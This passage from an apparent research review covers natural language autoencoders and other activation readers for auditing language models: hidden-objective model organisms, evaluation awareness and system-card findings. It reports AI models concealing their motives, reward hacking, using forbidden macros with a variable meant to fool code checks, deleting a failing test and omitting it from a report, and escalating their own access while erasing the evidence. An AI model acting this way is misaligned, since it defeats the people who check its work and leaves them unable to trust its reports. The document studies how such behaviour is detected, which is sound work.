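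The researchers take this as evidence that the explanation captures what the model believes about the reward. Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker interpretation, in which adding the direction works like adding the sentence "Even numbers bring a penalty" to the prompt. The model would respond to such a sentence whether or not the original explanation had described its state correctly. The experiment is also fragile, since small changes to the prompt alter how often Opus picks even numbers, and the researchers could not reproduce the behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

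### Private codes and copied text

There are two obvious ways for an NLA to score well without explaining anything. The verbalizer and reconstructor could develop a private code hidden in the wording, the steganography that ARC warned about in 2022. Alternatively, the verbalizer could guess the text the target model was reading and write it out. The reconstructor is a copy of the target model's early and middle layers, so it would produce nearly the same activation from the same text.

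Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the explanations contained a private code by changing their wording but keeping their meaning, and measuring how much the FVE fell. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their passages and translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow as training continued. If the information were in the exact wording, the FVE should have fallen much more. Condensing an explanation into two or three sentences, or rewriting it to remove contradictions, lowered the FVE substantially, but these changes delete content as well as altering the style.

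Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran a similar check on one publicly released NLA, using a model that had played no part in the training to rewrite the explanations. Rewriting did 2.1% as much damage as substituting an explanation of a different activation. Two groups have now looked for a private code and not found one. Anthropic's researchers nevertheless think one would probably develop with enough training, and Kantamneni, who helped develop the method, considers it reasonable to try paraphrasing explanations during training as a precaution.

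Copying is harder to exclude. At fewer than 500 tokens, the explanations are too short to reproduce a whole training text, but they can reproduce the end of one, and Anthropic's NLAs sometimes quote whole sentences. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of each text, with no explanation, and it reached an FVE of 0.64, which suggests how much copying could achieve. For the same model, an NLA that took in activations from 12 consecutive positions reached about 0.8 and quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for their standard NLA.

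The central problem, according to Chalnev, is that the method rewards any text that puts the reconstructor in a similar state, whether or not the text gives the activation's meaning. In one test, the system rebuilt an activation from its explanation and looked for the nearest match among 1,000 activations. It identified the right one 95.7% of the time, yet most of the explanations were guesses about the surrounding text. Such guesses may be accurate but of little use to somebody who already has the text.

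Explanations become more informative as reconstruction improves. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave three Claude NLAs five tests in which the researchers could predict what an activation should contain, such as a user's occupation implied by a conversation. Scores rose during training for all three, though sometimes by very little. The Opus 4.6 NLA, for example, went from 83% to 86% on a classification test. Its explanations also largely agreed with the features that a sparse autoencoder found in the same activations, although the features tend to be broader than the claims in the explanations. The writing got steadily worse, as one would expect, because the reward doesn't depend on its quality.

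### Confabulation

A confabulation is a claim that nothing in the activation or its context supports. For example, the explanation for the rabbit couplet quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which was not in the prompt. Readers can catch some confabulations by checking the text, but they can't check claims about a model's plans or suspicions this way. Researchers have therefore measured confabulation on claims about the text and hope the results apply more widely.

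Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary texts and had Claude Haiku 4.5 split each explanation into claims and compare them with the text. General claims were more reliable than specific ones. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that 64% of claims about the theme were true, compared with 28% of claims that named a person, place or other entity and 24% of claims about details. Most false claims were still related to the subject. For a passage on Korean history, one explanation named a historical source that would have suited the passage but did not appear in it.

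Chalnev saw the same pattern in a much smaller system. Given a word problem in which Alice hands out apples, the verbalizer described Sarah giving away marbles. The activation may have contained the outline of the event without the names, or the names may have been there and the verbalizer failed to read them. For arithmetic, Chalnev could show that the verbalizer missed information in the activation. On problems of medium difficulty, a linear probe read the first digit of the answer from the activation every time, while the verbalizer mostly wrote numbers like 5, 10 and 12 regardless of the answer. Kantamneni confirms that Anthropic's NLAs also do poorly with numbers.

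The Anthropic researchers generated an explanation for each of the last ten tokens of a text and counted how often a claim about the final token also appeared in the earlier explanations. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. Auditors therefore read explanations for themes and give more weight to a specific claim if it appears at several positions. However, neighbouring activations share most of their context, so the verbalizer could well make the same mistake about all of them.

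The reconstructor provides another, limited check on explanations. Deleting a false claim from the explanation should not make the reconstructor's copy of the activation much worse. On average, deleting true claims did more damage than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text did more damage than deleting unrelated ones. But the results for individual texts were too noisy to reliably identify false claims.

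Denamganaï set a harder test, using the reconstructor to choose between complete descriptions of an activation. It picked the right one in all 320 comparisons when the rival described an activation from a different conversation, but only 60.2% of the time when the rival was a fluent copy with one false claim inserted. Guessing would give 50%, and with 35 cases the standard error was 6.7 percentage points, so the second result is hard to distinguish from chance. The test also assumes that the verbalizer's own explanation is true, which it often isn't, and undetected errors in it could blur the comparison. The gap between the two results is still large, and the training objective explains it, because the reward compares an explanation with one activation and never requires the explanation to exclude a similar but false description.

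More training does not appear to solve the problem. For the Claude NLAs, the share of false claims stayed roughly flat while the FVE rose, and for the small Qwen model it increased. The verbalizer could also make inferences that the target model has not made, as an activation oracle can. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think this is less likely than with a model that reads the whole text, because a verbalizer receives only one activation.

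### The cost of reading

Reinforcement learning for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. That is 576 processor-hours for one layer of a medium-sized model, not counting the warm start.

Using an NLA also takes a lot of computation, since each activation requires an explanation of about 500 tokens. Explaining every position in a 10,000-token conversation would require generating five million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to do this for much longer conversations. They also rule out using an NLA on every token while a large model is in training, though a linear probe might be able to do this.

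An auditor can avoid training a new NLA if an existing one works on a modified version of its target model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that NLAs transfer to lightly fine-tuned models with little loss of FVE. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether the explanations also remain useful by applying verbalizers for four base models to twelve versions fine-tuned to play the Taboo game. The verbalizers had not trained on the new weights or behaviour, yet their explanations contained the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions.

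Reading a sample of positions is often enough if the information is spread widely enough. If 14% of positions mention the secret and the positions are independent, ten chosen at random would include at least one mention about 78% of the time. An auditor would then have to recognize that one word among several thousand was the secret.

### Wider inputs and a reward for accuracy

Bazzani and Mossing tried to make NLAs more useful for audits and built tests to check whether they had succeeded. Their target model was Qwen3-8B. They trained their standard NLA following Anthropic's method, using activations from layer 24 and 500 iterations of reinforcement learning.

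One group of tests concerns latent knowledge. The researchers chose the age of a blog's author, the period when a book was written and the native language of someone writing in English. Each could help a model predict the next word, but an assistant has probably had little training in stating it. The researchers removed texts that gave the answer away, then gave Qwen either the text or the NLA's explanations of a few randomly chosen positions, and phrased the question in 32 ways. Qwen was more accurate with the explanations for almost every phrasing.

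This is good evidence that the explanations revealed knowledge Qwen could not otherwise express. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when it read only the text, so this knowledge was hardly latent for a more capable reader.

Another test measures whether explanations reveal why a model made a mistake. Qwen saw 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square next to the correct option, then one with the square next to a wrong option. If Qwen chose the marked option but answered correctly once the researchers removed the square, the hint had misled it. If it gave the same wrong answer either way, the hint had made no difference. Claude Opus 4.8 was given an explanation of the activation at the final square and had to judge which had happened. In a third test, Qwen could not complete clerical tasks because a tool was broken, and the researchers checked whether explanations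 revealed that it had invented the result. Phrases such as "mock license records" counted as revealing this. This test's results varied too much between training runs to be used for comparing different NLAs.

The first change to the method gave the verbalizer activations from 28 layers instead of one. The standard NLA had revealed some secret words more reliably from an early layer than from layer 24, even though it was trained only on layer 24, so a single layer clearly left out some information. The reconstructor still rebuilt only layer 24, because adding other layers to its task brought no clear benefit. The new NLA was more sensitive than the standard one to concepts the researchers injected at layer 12, and did about as well or better on the other tests.

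The second change, attention pooling, adds information from earlier positions. A small trained module compares the current activation with each earlier one, and combines the earlier ones into a single list:

pooled list = *w*₁ × *V**h*₁ + *w*₂ × *V**h*₂ + …

*V* is a learned matrix, and the weights *w* add up to one and are largest for the positions that match best. The verbalizer therefore gets a summary of the preceding text as one extra activation. This improved results on the historical periods test and made little difference elsewhere.

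The researchers also tried to reduce computation by averaging the activations over a stretch of text and explaining the average. Whether this works depends on how widely the information is spread. Mentions of a secret word were concentrated at the start of the assistant's reply, so a wider average diluted them. A signal at one position in 64 contributes only a 64th of the average. Signs of an invented result appeared throughout the invented passage, and averaging made them clearer until the window became longer than the passage. Training an NLA on averages of different widths helped it with wide windows, but the researchers did not include this in their improved version.

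The last change addresses confabulation directly. For 50 further iterations, Claude Opus 4.8 scored each explanation from 1 to 9 for accuracy, using the text and four possible continuations that Qwen had written. With *s* as the score, the new reward was

reward = reconstruction reward + 0.0213 × (*s* − 5) / 4

An explanation with a score of 9 therefore gained 0.0213, and one with a score of 1 lost the same amount. The multiplier is small because explanations of the same activation differ little in how well they reconstruct it. With this multiplier, accuracy accounted for about half of the variation in reward. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate, and the only meaningful loss was some sensitivity to injected concepts.

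When the researchers had instead penalised false claims throughout training, the explanations became vague. For a notice about a university's Korean language event, the standard NLA wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola. The NLA with the longer penalty described an academic event "involving Korean language or cultural participation", which is correct but much less specific. A verbalizer can avoid false claims by decoding the activation more accurately or by making vaguer claims, and vagueness is apparently easier to learn. A brief penalty at the end of training leaves less time to learn it, and explanations went only from 3.2 to 3.6 on a scale of vagueness.

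The reward for accuracy also doesn't cover claims about the model's inner state, which auditors would most like to check. Opus's instructions give these claims no credit and no penalty, because Opus cannot verify them. More accurate descriptions of the text may indicate that the verbalizer has become more careful in general, but the experiment does not test this.

The improved NLA, which combined many layers, attention pooling and the brief accuracy reward, did better than the standard one on most of the tests, but not at identifying misleading hints or the age of a blog's author. Scores on those two tests stopped rising after the first 100 iterations of training with every version of the method. The activations may contain little information about misleading hints or the author's age. An activation does not necessarily encode what the model would have answered without the hint, and even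 Opus 4.8 had much more difficulty inferring an author's age from the text than inferring the other attributes.

The historical period of a book and the method Qwen had used to solve a maths problem both became easier to read from the explanations during the first 100 iterations, then harder, while reconstruction continued to improve. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that an explanation has limited space, and that training gradually replaces facts useful to an auditor with facts that improve reconstruction more. Secret words and injected concepts, however, became easier to read for most of the training. A developer who chose the version with the highest FVE would therefore get an NLA that was better at revealing a secret word but worse at showing how the model had solved a problem.

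## Auditing trained models with a translation

Most alignment methods reward good behaviour whatever motive produces it. A model that tries to serve its users and one that tries to get a high score may therefore give similar answers after the same training. Auditors can look for the difference by testing the model's activations with a held-out reader, one that was not used in training.

Researchers test such audits on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a particular flaw. The auditors don't know what the flaw is, but the people who score them do.

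### A hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) introduced a widely used model organism that imitates a known weakness of reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that method, people rate some of a model's answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and its predictions serve as the reward. If the reward model has a systematic error, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate, the model being trained can score well by exploiting it.

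Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the organism as a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained in two stages. In the first, the model trained on text that included synthetic documents about an invented research paper, supposedly from the University of Oxford. The paper lists 52 preferences that all reward models are said to share, from a harmless liking for chocolate in recipes to a harmful dislike of advising people to see a doctor. In the second, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences when it answers users, and to conceal this.

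The resulting model has dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, asking for tips and breaking coding conventions, which share one motive: it has learned that reward models score such answers highly. Noticing the habits is fairly easy, but an auditor succeeds only by finding the motive. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) reports that three of the four human teams that attempted the audit succeeded.

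A person can attempt an audit like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Bricken, Wang and colleagues therefore gave the task to an AI agent that could talk to the organism, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent succeeded 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its first hypothesis. Pooling many agents' findings raised the success rate to 42%. The researchers had used this organism while developing the agent, so both figures may be somewhat too high.

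Interpretability tools were important to the agent's success. But according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the agent could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the organism, and failed with one whose training data left out the documents about the Oxford paper. The sparse autoencoder may have worked mainly as a complicated way to search for those documents. In a real audit, the data that caused a bad motive might be extremely rare, or no particular data might have caused it.

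### Audits with and without the NLA

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the audit with an NLA. They trained the NLA and a new sparse autoencoder only on generic text. But both halves of the NLA started as copies of the organism, so their initial weights already contained what the organism had learned from the Oxford documents. This is realistic, because developers auditing their own model could also start from a copy of it.

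The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it lacked knowledge of the original experiment. It could talk to the organism in every condition, and in some it could also read NLA explanations, inspect sparse autoencoder features or search the training data. It formed and tested hypotheses on its own, then submitted a report that had to name the root cause and list as many of the resulting behaviours as it could find.

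Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports. A report won if it established that the organism knew about reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon, for example by naming the Oxford paper or by citing evidence from the activations that the organism classed its own behaviour as such a bias. The earlier study's grader had given too little credit for the second kind of evidence, so the researchers added a clause to accept it. They then adjusted the grader until its scores matched their own on 22 reports, and left it unchanged for the experiment. The added clause is reasonable, but a single NLA explanation with the right phrase could provide much of what a report needs to win.

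Auditors with the NLA but no access to the training data won between 12% and 15% of the time. Anthropic reports that auditors without the NLA won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical successful run, the auditor asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and read the explanations across the organism's response. Some of these explanations described the behaviour as an instance of "known reward model biases", most often at the token that opens the assistant's turn.

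This is a large relative improvement, though about seven in eight audits still failed. If 13% of audits succeed and the audits are independent, ten audits would include at least one success about 75% of the time. The developers would still have to recognise the correct report among ten conflicting ones. Bricken and colleagues' pooled result of 42% shows that combining many runs helps but doesn't solve the problem. The two studies used different auditors and software, so their success rates are not directly comparable.

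The benefit also depended on which training data the auditor could search. The NLA still raised the win rate when the auditor had data from every stage of training. With only first-stage data, the auditor often searched for "reward model", found the Oxford documents almost immediately, and gained nothing from the NLA. Surprisingly, auditors did better with only first-stage data than with data from every stage. They seemed to assume that misalignment comes from the later stages, and mostly searched the data from those stages when they had it. The sparse autoencoder did not reliably help in any condition. For example, it had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but its features did not reveal the general idea of a reward-model bias.

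The NLA mainly helped auditors connect an odd habit they had already noticed to the motive behind it. It did not significantly increase the number of odd habits they found. A developer might therefore get more from an NLA when a model has already done something strange than when all its behaviour looks normal.

The result also depends on the layer. The researchers read activations from just before the middle of the organism, where Lindsey and colleagues had previously found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through, the usual depth for the Claude NLAs, often mentioned specific habits but never reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would have no earlier work to consult and could easily choose a layer where the motive is missing. The 12% to 15% is best read as what an NLA can achieve at a well-chosen layer.

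The NLA's output also seems to depend on how long it has trained. The researchers applied it at several stages of its training to nine prompts, including "What is your hidden goal?" and a request for an omelette recipe. Mentions of reward models generally became more common as training continued, but they also rose sharply around the halfway point and then fell again, which the researchers cannot explain.

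### Which tools help an auditor

One organism is a narrow basis for judging a tool, so Sheshadri and colleagues built a benchmark of 56 models to compare tools more broadly. They chose 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests or a habit of inventing citations about AI safety. They trained each behaviour into Llama 3.3 70B in two ways, using either conversations that demonstrate it or synthetic documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways. One method had the model imitate answers that reveal nothing, and a stricter one also penalised confessions. The benchmark includes every combination of behaviour and training methods.

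The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the target model and use one additional tool. At the end, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and one correct guess counted as success. The researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool. Here are some of the averages:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
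| Sampling the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target continues a raw text outside the chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of the assistant's. In prefilling, the auditor supplies the first words of the answer. The helper model writes a varied set of prompts for each tool and collects the results. None of these three tools uses activations, and none beat ordinary chat until the helper model took over writing the prompts.

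The benchmark also included five tools that read or alter activations. The easiest models to audit had been trained on documents and then, with the milder method, trained not to confess. On these models, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Activation oracles were among the strongest tools. But on models trained more strictly not to confess, the average success rate was 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points lower with the tools than with ordinary chat. This is discouraging because such tools are most needed when a model conceals its behavior well.

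The benefits varied from one behaviour to another. One version of the model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever it discussed specific laws. The auditor discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and 14 with an activation oracle, but in 15 with prefilling and a helper model. Another behaviour was to give Anthropic's researchers only praise. No tool that used activations helped the auditor find it. But when the auditor had the target write users' messages, the target produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the auditor identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

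Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool can produce good evidence that the auditor fails to use. One target wrote programs that cheat on impossible problems by storing the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder gave a relevant clue, features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the auditors asked generic questions about puzzles and code. Another tool queried an activation oracle five times about every token in 50 prompts. Its raw output was too long and noisy for the auditor to use until the researchers added several stages of filtering.

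AuditBench did not include NLAs, and its task is to find a behaviour, not the motive behind a set of behaviours. In the Haiku experiment, the NLA helped little in finding behaviours but a good deal in finding the motive. The two studies are therefore compatible, and AuditBench does not measure how well NLAs would find motives in other models.

Results on organisms also depend on how researchers train them. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, examined 19 small models with three harmless quirks between them. The logit lens revealed a quirk more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. Crude training that damages an organism can therefore make a reader seem less effective than it is. Narrow training can have the opposite effect by leaving unusually obvious traces in the activations. Wang and colleagues found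 such traces in models trained on synthetic documents, the method used for half of the AuditBench models and the first stage of the Haiku organism. They note that neither Marks and colleagues nor Sheshadri and colleagues reported how natural their models' activations were.

Organisms usually do no more than avoid confessing. A model prompted to deceive its auditors actively can mislead an audit into a wrong conclusion.

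### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Claude Opus 4.6 is a commercial model with no planted flaw to check an audit against. The audit here concerns whether it recognises safety tests. One of Anthropic's tests checks whether the model blackmails an engineer named Kyle after learning that he is about to replace it and is having an affair. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him and never mentioned that it might be in a test, but an NLA explanation included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

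If the explanation is right, the model's restraint is weaker evidence of how it would behave with a real Kyle. Researchers can't directly observe what the model represents about its situation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should make the model more or less likely to recognise a test, and checked whether the NLA's measurements changed accordingly.

For each transcript, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses and generated an explanation at each. A language model then flagged the transcript if any explanation referred to a test or benchmark. Explanations that mention an evaluation were hard to separate from those that only describe the format of a task. For example, "consistent with swebench task format" counted as awareness, while "methodically analyzing Django/sentry code" did not. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand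 and agreed with the language model on 97% of them.

They first compared evaluations with real use. The method flagged two of 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using Claude Code, a coding assistant, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged fewer than 1% of transcripts from real claude.ai traffic. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. The rate was 16% on a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of programming tasks.

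The difference is in the expected direction, but evaluations and real conversations also differ in wording and subject. A verbalizer that responded only to the style of benchmark questions would produce a similar pattern.

The second manipulation, steering, leaves the prompt unchanged. The researchers took the model's activations for a prompt announcing a test and subtracted those for a matched control prompt. They added the resulting direction to the model's activations at every layer, scaled to a tenth of the average activation length at the middle layer. On all six evaluations they tried, steering towards awareness made the NLA flag more transcripts, and steering away made it flag fewer. In older data from the Opus 4.6 audit, three evaluations had enough awareness to reduce, and on those its rate fell steadily as the researchers steered harder against it.

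This rules out the prompt's wording as the explanation, but the researchers had just added a direction for "test" to the activations the NLA was reading. A higher rate may partly show that the NLA can describe what they added. Steering away from awareness in those three evaluations was more informative. It also reduced the model's own remarks about being tested, so the direction evidently affects something the model uses when it writes.

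For the third manipulation, Claude rewrote the users' messages in eleven evaluations to sound more like real requests. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted to know which of four substances it was. In all eleven evaluations, the NLA flagged the rewritten versions no more often than the originals, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

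Together, the manipulations are reasonable evidence that the measurement rises and falls with the model's awareness of tests, but they don't show how much awareness a given score represents. For example, a rate of 26% on SWE-bench Verified doesn't mean the model assigns a 26% probability to being tested, or that it recognises 26% of the problems as tests.

The share of transcripts flagged depends on the number of tokens explained in each, and the choice of 50 is arbitrary. Suppose each explanation has a 0.5% chance of mentioning a test, independently of the others. With 50 tokens per transcript, the method would flag 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or about 22%, of transcripts. With 200 tokens, it would flag about 63% of the same model's transcripts.

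The method can also miss awareness that is explicit in the model's responses. On the blackmail test, the responses expressed suspicion of a test more often than the NLA detected any awareness. Such remarks made up a small part of responses several thousand tokens long, so a random sample of 50 tokens would often miss them. But even the explanations of tokens right next to a remark did not mention a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measurement only for comparisons, such as finding which of two versions of a test the model recognises more often.

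### Readers in system cards

Developers of large models usually publish a system card with each release, which reports the model's capabilities and safety test results. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tried activation oracles, sparse autoencoder features and attribution graphs, which estimate how much each feature contributed to an output. It also used NLAs in the audit before release, and two of its investigations show what an NLA explanation can add to other evidence.

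Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, the user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The NLA explanations referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". Across five transcripts with five different languages, the explanations mentioned the language of the reply long before the reply began and rarely mentioned others. The researchers suspected that some training examples had the user's message translated into English but the answer left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

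In the second investigation, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that the testers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. According to the explanations, it had already worked out the answer before calling the tool. An attribution graph supported this: it showed that features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was still reading the question.

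The explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. That conclusion is less secure than the one about arithmetic because it relies on the explanations not mentioning deception earlier, and the blackmail test shows that NLAs can miss things.

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview makes more use of NLAs. Anthropic describes a simulated conversation in which the model came to suspect that the user was considering suicide and offered crisis contacts. In its written reasoning, the model treated the user as a real person in distress, but NLA explanations at the start of its turn described an assistant "being systematically evaluated against a rubric". *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of third-party notes on the card, gives overall figures for Anthropic's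 behavioural audits. Only the activations indicated awareness of a test in 6.5% of turns, only the model's words did in 0.8%, and both did in 0.3%. Leaving aside the 9.4% of turns that were unclear, the activations indicated awareness in about a quarter of the turns in which the model expressed it, which is a low rate given that awareness is easiest to establish in those turns.

To learn whether awareness of being tested affected behaviour, Anthropic suppressed three related directions in an early version of Mythos Preview: one for being tested, one for being monitored, and one for behaving differently when observed. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately, mainly through helping users with harmful requests. Deception scores rose only slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. Even with the directions suppressed, the model misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 did normally. The tests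 had therefore made the model look only somewhat better than it was.

The card also reports two cases from training in which the explanations mentioned grading and the model's text did not. In the first, Mythos Preview had to complete a task without macros, which are small automated scripts. It used macros anyway and added an unused variable, "No_macro_used=True", at the top of its code. The explanations at that variable described it as a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics".

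In the second case, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke a sixth test, so it deleted that test's file and didn't mention this in its report. The NLA's explanations mentioned grading at about 10% of tokens, including a worry about a penalty for deleting tests. Sparse autoencoder features indicated deliberate rule-breaking but not awareness of a grader. Anthropic trusts the NLA on this point because the mentions were so frequent, and suspects that its sparse autoencoders were too small to have learned the relevant feature.

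That may be right, but the instructions for this task mentioned a reward, so an explanation about grading could also reflect what the model had read. Anthropic did not test whether the model's representation of a grader affected what it did. In both cases the misconduct is visible in the transcript, and the NLA adds a possible motive.

Bazzani and Mossing describe a more serious incident with an early version of Mythos Preview. The model gave itself greater access to a computer system and removed the evidence, and the NLA explanations described the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. They also report that NLAs revealed apparent reasoning about a grader during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, whose system card Anthropic published in May 2026. Neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading in those cases, so the prompt is a less likely source of the idea than in the deleted-test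 case.

Bazzani and Mossing say that audits before release commonly use NLAs, and both of their examples come from Anthropic. Researchers have developed probes for Google's Gemini models, but those are for monitoring models in use rather than auditing them before release.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* praises the card for being candid about its limits but argues that it underestimates the model's awareness of being tested. It also objects that most of the evaluators belong to the same family of models as the one they evaluate, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. This objection applies especially to the Claude NLAs, because their warm start relied on text written by Claude Opus 4.5, and in the auditing experiment one Claude model read the explanations and another graded its report. The inquiry into language switching is less vulnerable because it found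 faulty training examples that people could read for themselves.

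## Whether a translation tells more than the transcript

An auditor who reads an NLA explanation saying that the target model suspects a test has usually read the conversation too, and might have suspected a test without the explanation. Activations contain much of the text that the target model is processing. A capable language model translating them could reconstruct this text, work out what a model would probably think of it, and report that. It would resemble the human simulator from the ELK proposal, but would imitate a model's view of the text instead of a person's. Many of its answers would be right, but the auditor could have got them from the transcript.

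Auditors want privileged information, meaning information in the activations that nobody could get from the input and output text alone. A reader can answer correctly without providing any, by reconstructing the text from the activations or by using general knowledge in its own weights. Researchers can test for this by removing the activations, or by asking about facts that the target model knows and the reader does not.

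### Readers without activations

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* starts with a test that earlier work used to evaluate readers. For example, the target model processes a text about the United States, and the reader has to name the country's currency. The researchers tested Patchscopes and a reader trained on the LatentQA questions. For comparison, they gave the same language model the original text and the question, without activations. For Llama 3.1 8B, the LatentQA reader and the model without activations both averaged 64%, while Patchscopes averaged 38%. For Ministral 8B, the model without activations did best, at 68%. A reader could therefore pass this test by recovering only the subject of the text.

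To test whether activations contain enough information to recover the text, the researchers trained another model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activations. They then gave the reconstructions to an ordinary Llama model, which was at least as accurate as the LatentQA reader on four of the six subjects and less accurate on the two about athletes. A reader could therefore succeed by reconstructing the text, although the experiment doesn't establish that the LatentQA reader works this way.

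The next experiment used PersonaQA, a collection of invented biographies later used to test activation oracles. The target model learned the biographies, but the reader did not. In the first version, people's names gave clues to their nationalities and tastes, and the LatentQA reader named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes so that names were no longer clues, it was right 3% of the time, and the readers' answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones the target model had learned. In a third version, with made-up countries and foods, both methods scored zero on every attribute.

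The researchers also reversed the arrangement, training the reader on the made-up biographies and giving it activations from a Llama model that had never learned them. An accurate reader would have had nothing to report, but the LatentQA reader gave the "right" answer to between 12% and 45% of the questions, depending on the attribute. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so some of these answers may be lucky guesses, but the reader still based its guesses on what it had learned in training.

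Despite these serious failures, readers may sometimes provide privileged information. The activation oracle identified some of the secret words in the Taboo game, which is hard to explain otherwise, although researchers had planted those words by fine-tuning. However, *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports that in experiments on Chinese models, the oracle's answers were at least as good without the activations.

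### Predicting the effect of an edit

Testing readers on ordinary behaviour requires questions about that behaviour with known answers. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) obtained thousands of such questions by experiment. Adam Karvonen had led the work on activation oracles and his three co-authors had helped develop NLAs, so they had no obvious reason to want the tools to fail.

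Their procedure, CHIVE, first has the target model answer several thousand prompts, 30 times each. Most of the prompts come from real chatbot conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 searches the answers for unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time. It then edits the prompt, has the target model answer 30 more times, and compares how often the behaviour occurs. It usually tries 10 to 15 edits before it proposes an explanation.

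In one conversation, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain an animation script that included this function:

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

Here "random" is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and "floor" rounds down. For randomNum(10, 2), the first part gives a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 makes the result 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and it got the range wrong in 26 of 30 answers. When Opus changed only the parameter names, to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30 answers. Other names that suggest a range, such as "upper" and "lower", also produced the error. Gemma had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

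Karvonen and colleagues turn each experiment into a claim that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They count a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they discard those in between. The claim about renaming the parameters is true, because the error rate fell by 83 points. The false claims are plausible too, because Opus had picked those edits as promising ones to try.

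A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, then receives the transcript and a claim, and estimates the probability that the claim is true. Some predictors could also consult one reader up to five times. They could ask an activation oracle any question about a chosen passage, or request NLA explanations or sparse autoencoder features for up to 32 positions at a time. None of them could run the edit or alter the activations, since this would come close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. Here are the AUROCs for 1,294 claims about Gemma, with predictors from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic:

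| Information available | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No reader improved any of the predictors, and two of them made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The researchers got the same result with Qwen3-8B as the target model and when they varied the number of consultations and positions. They also had another Claude model search overnight for better prompts and settings, without success. An AUROC of about 0.81 leaves room for improvement, but nobody knows how much is achievable, because some effects may be unpredictable without running the experiment.

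### Features, behaviours and the link between them

The readers did influence individual predictions. For the randomNum error, Karvonen and colleagues report an NLA explanation that described the model as "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which helped the predictor correctly attribute the error to the names.

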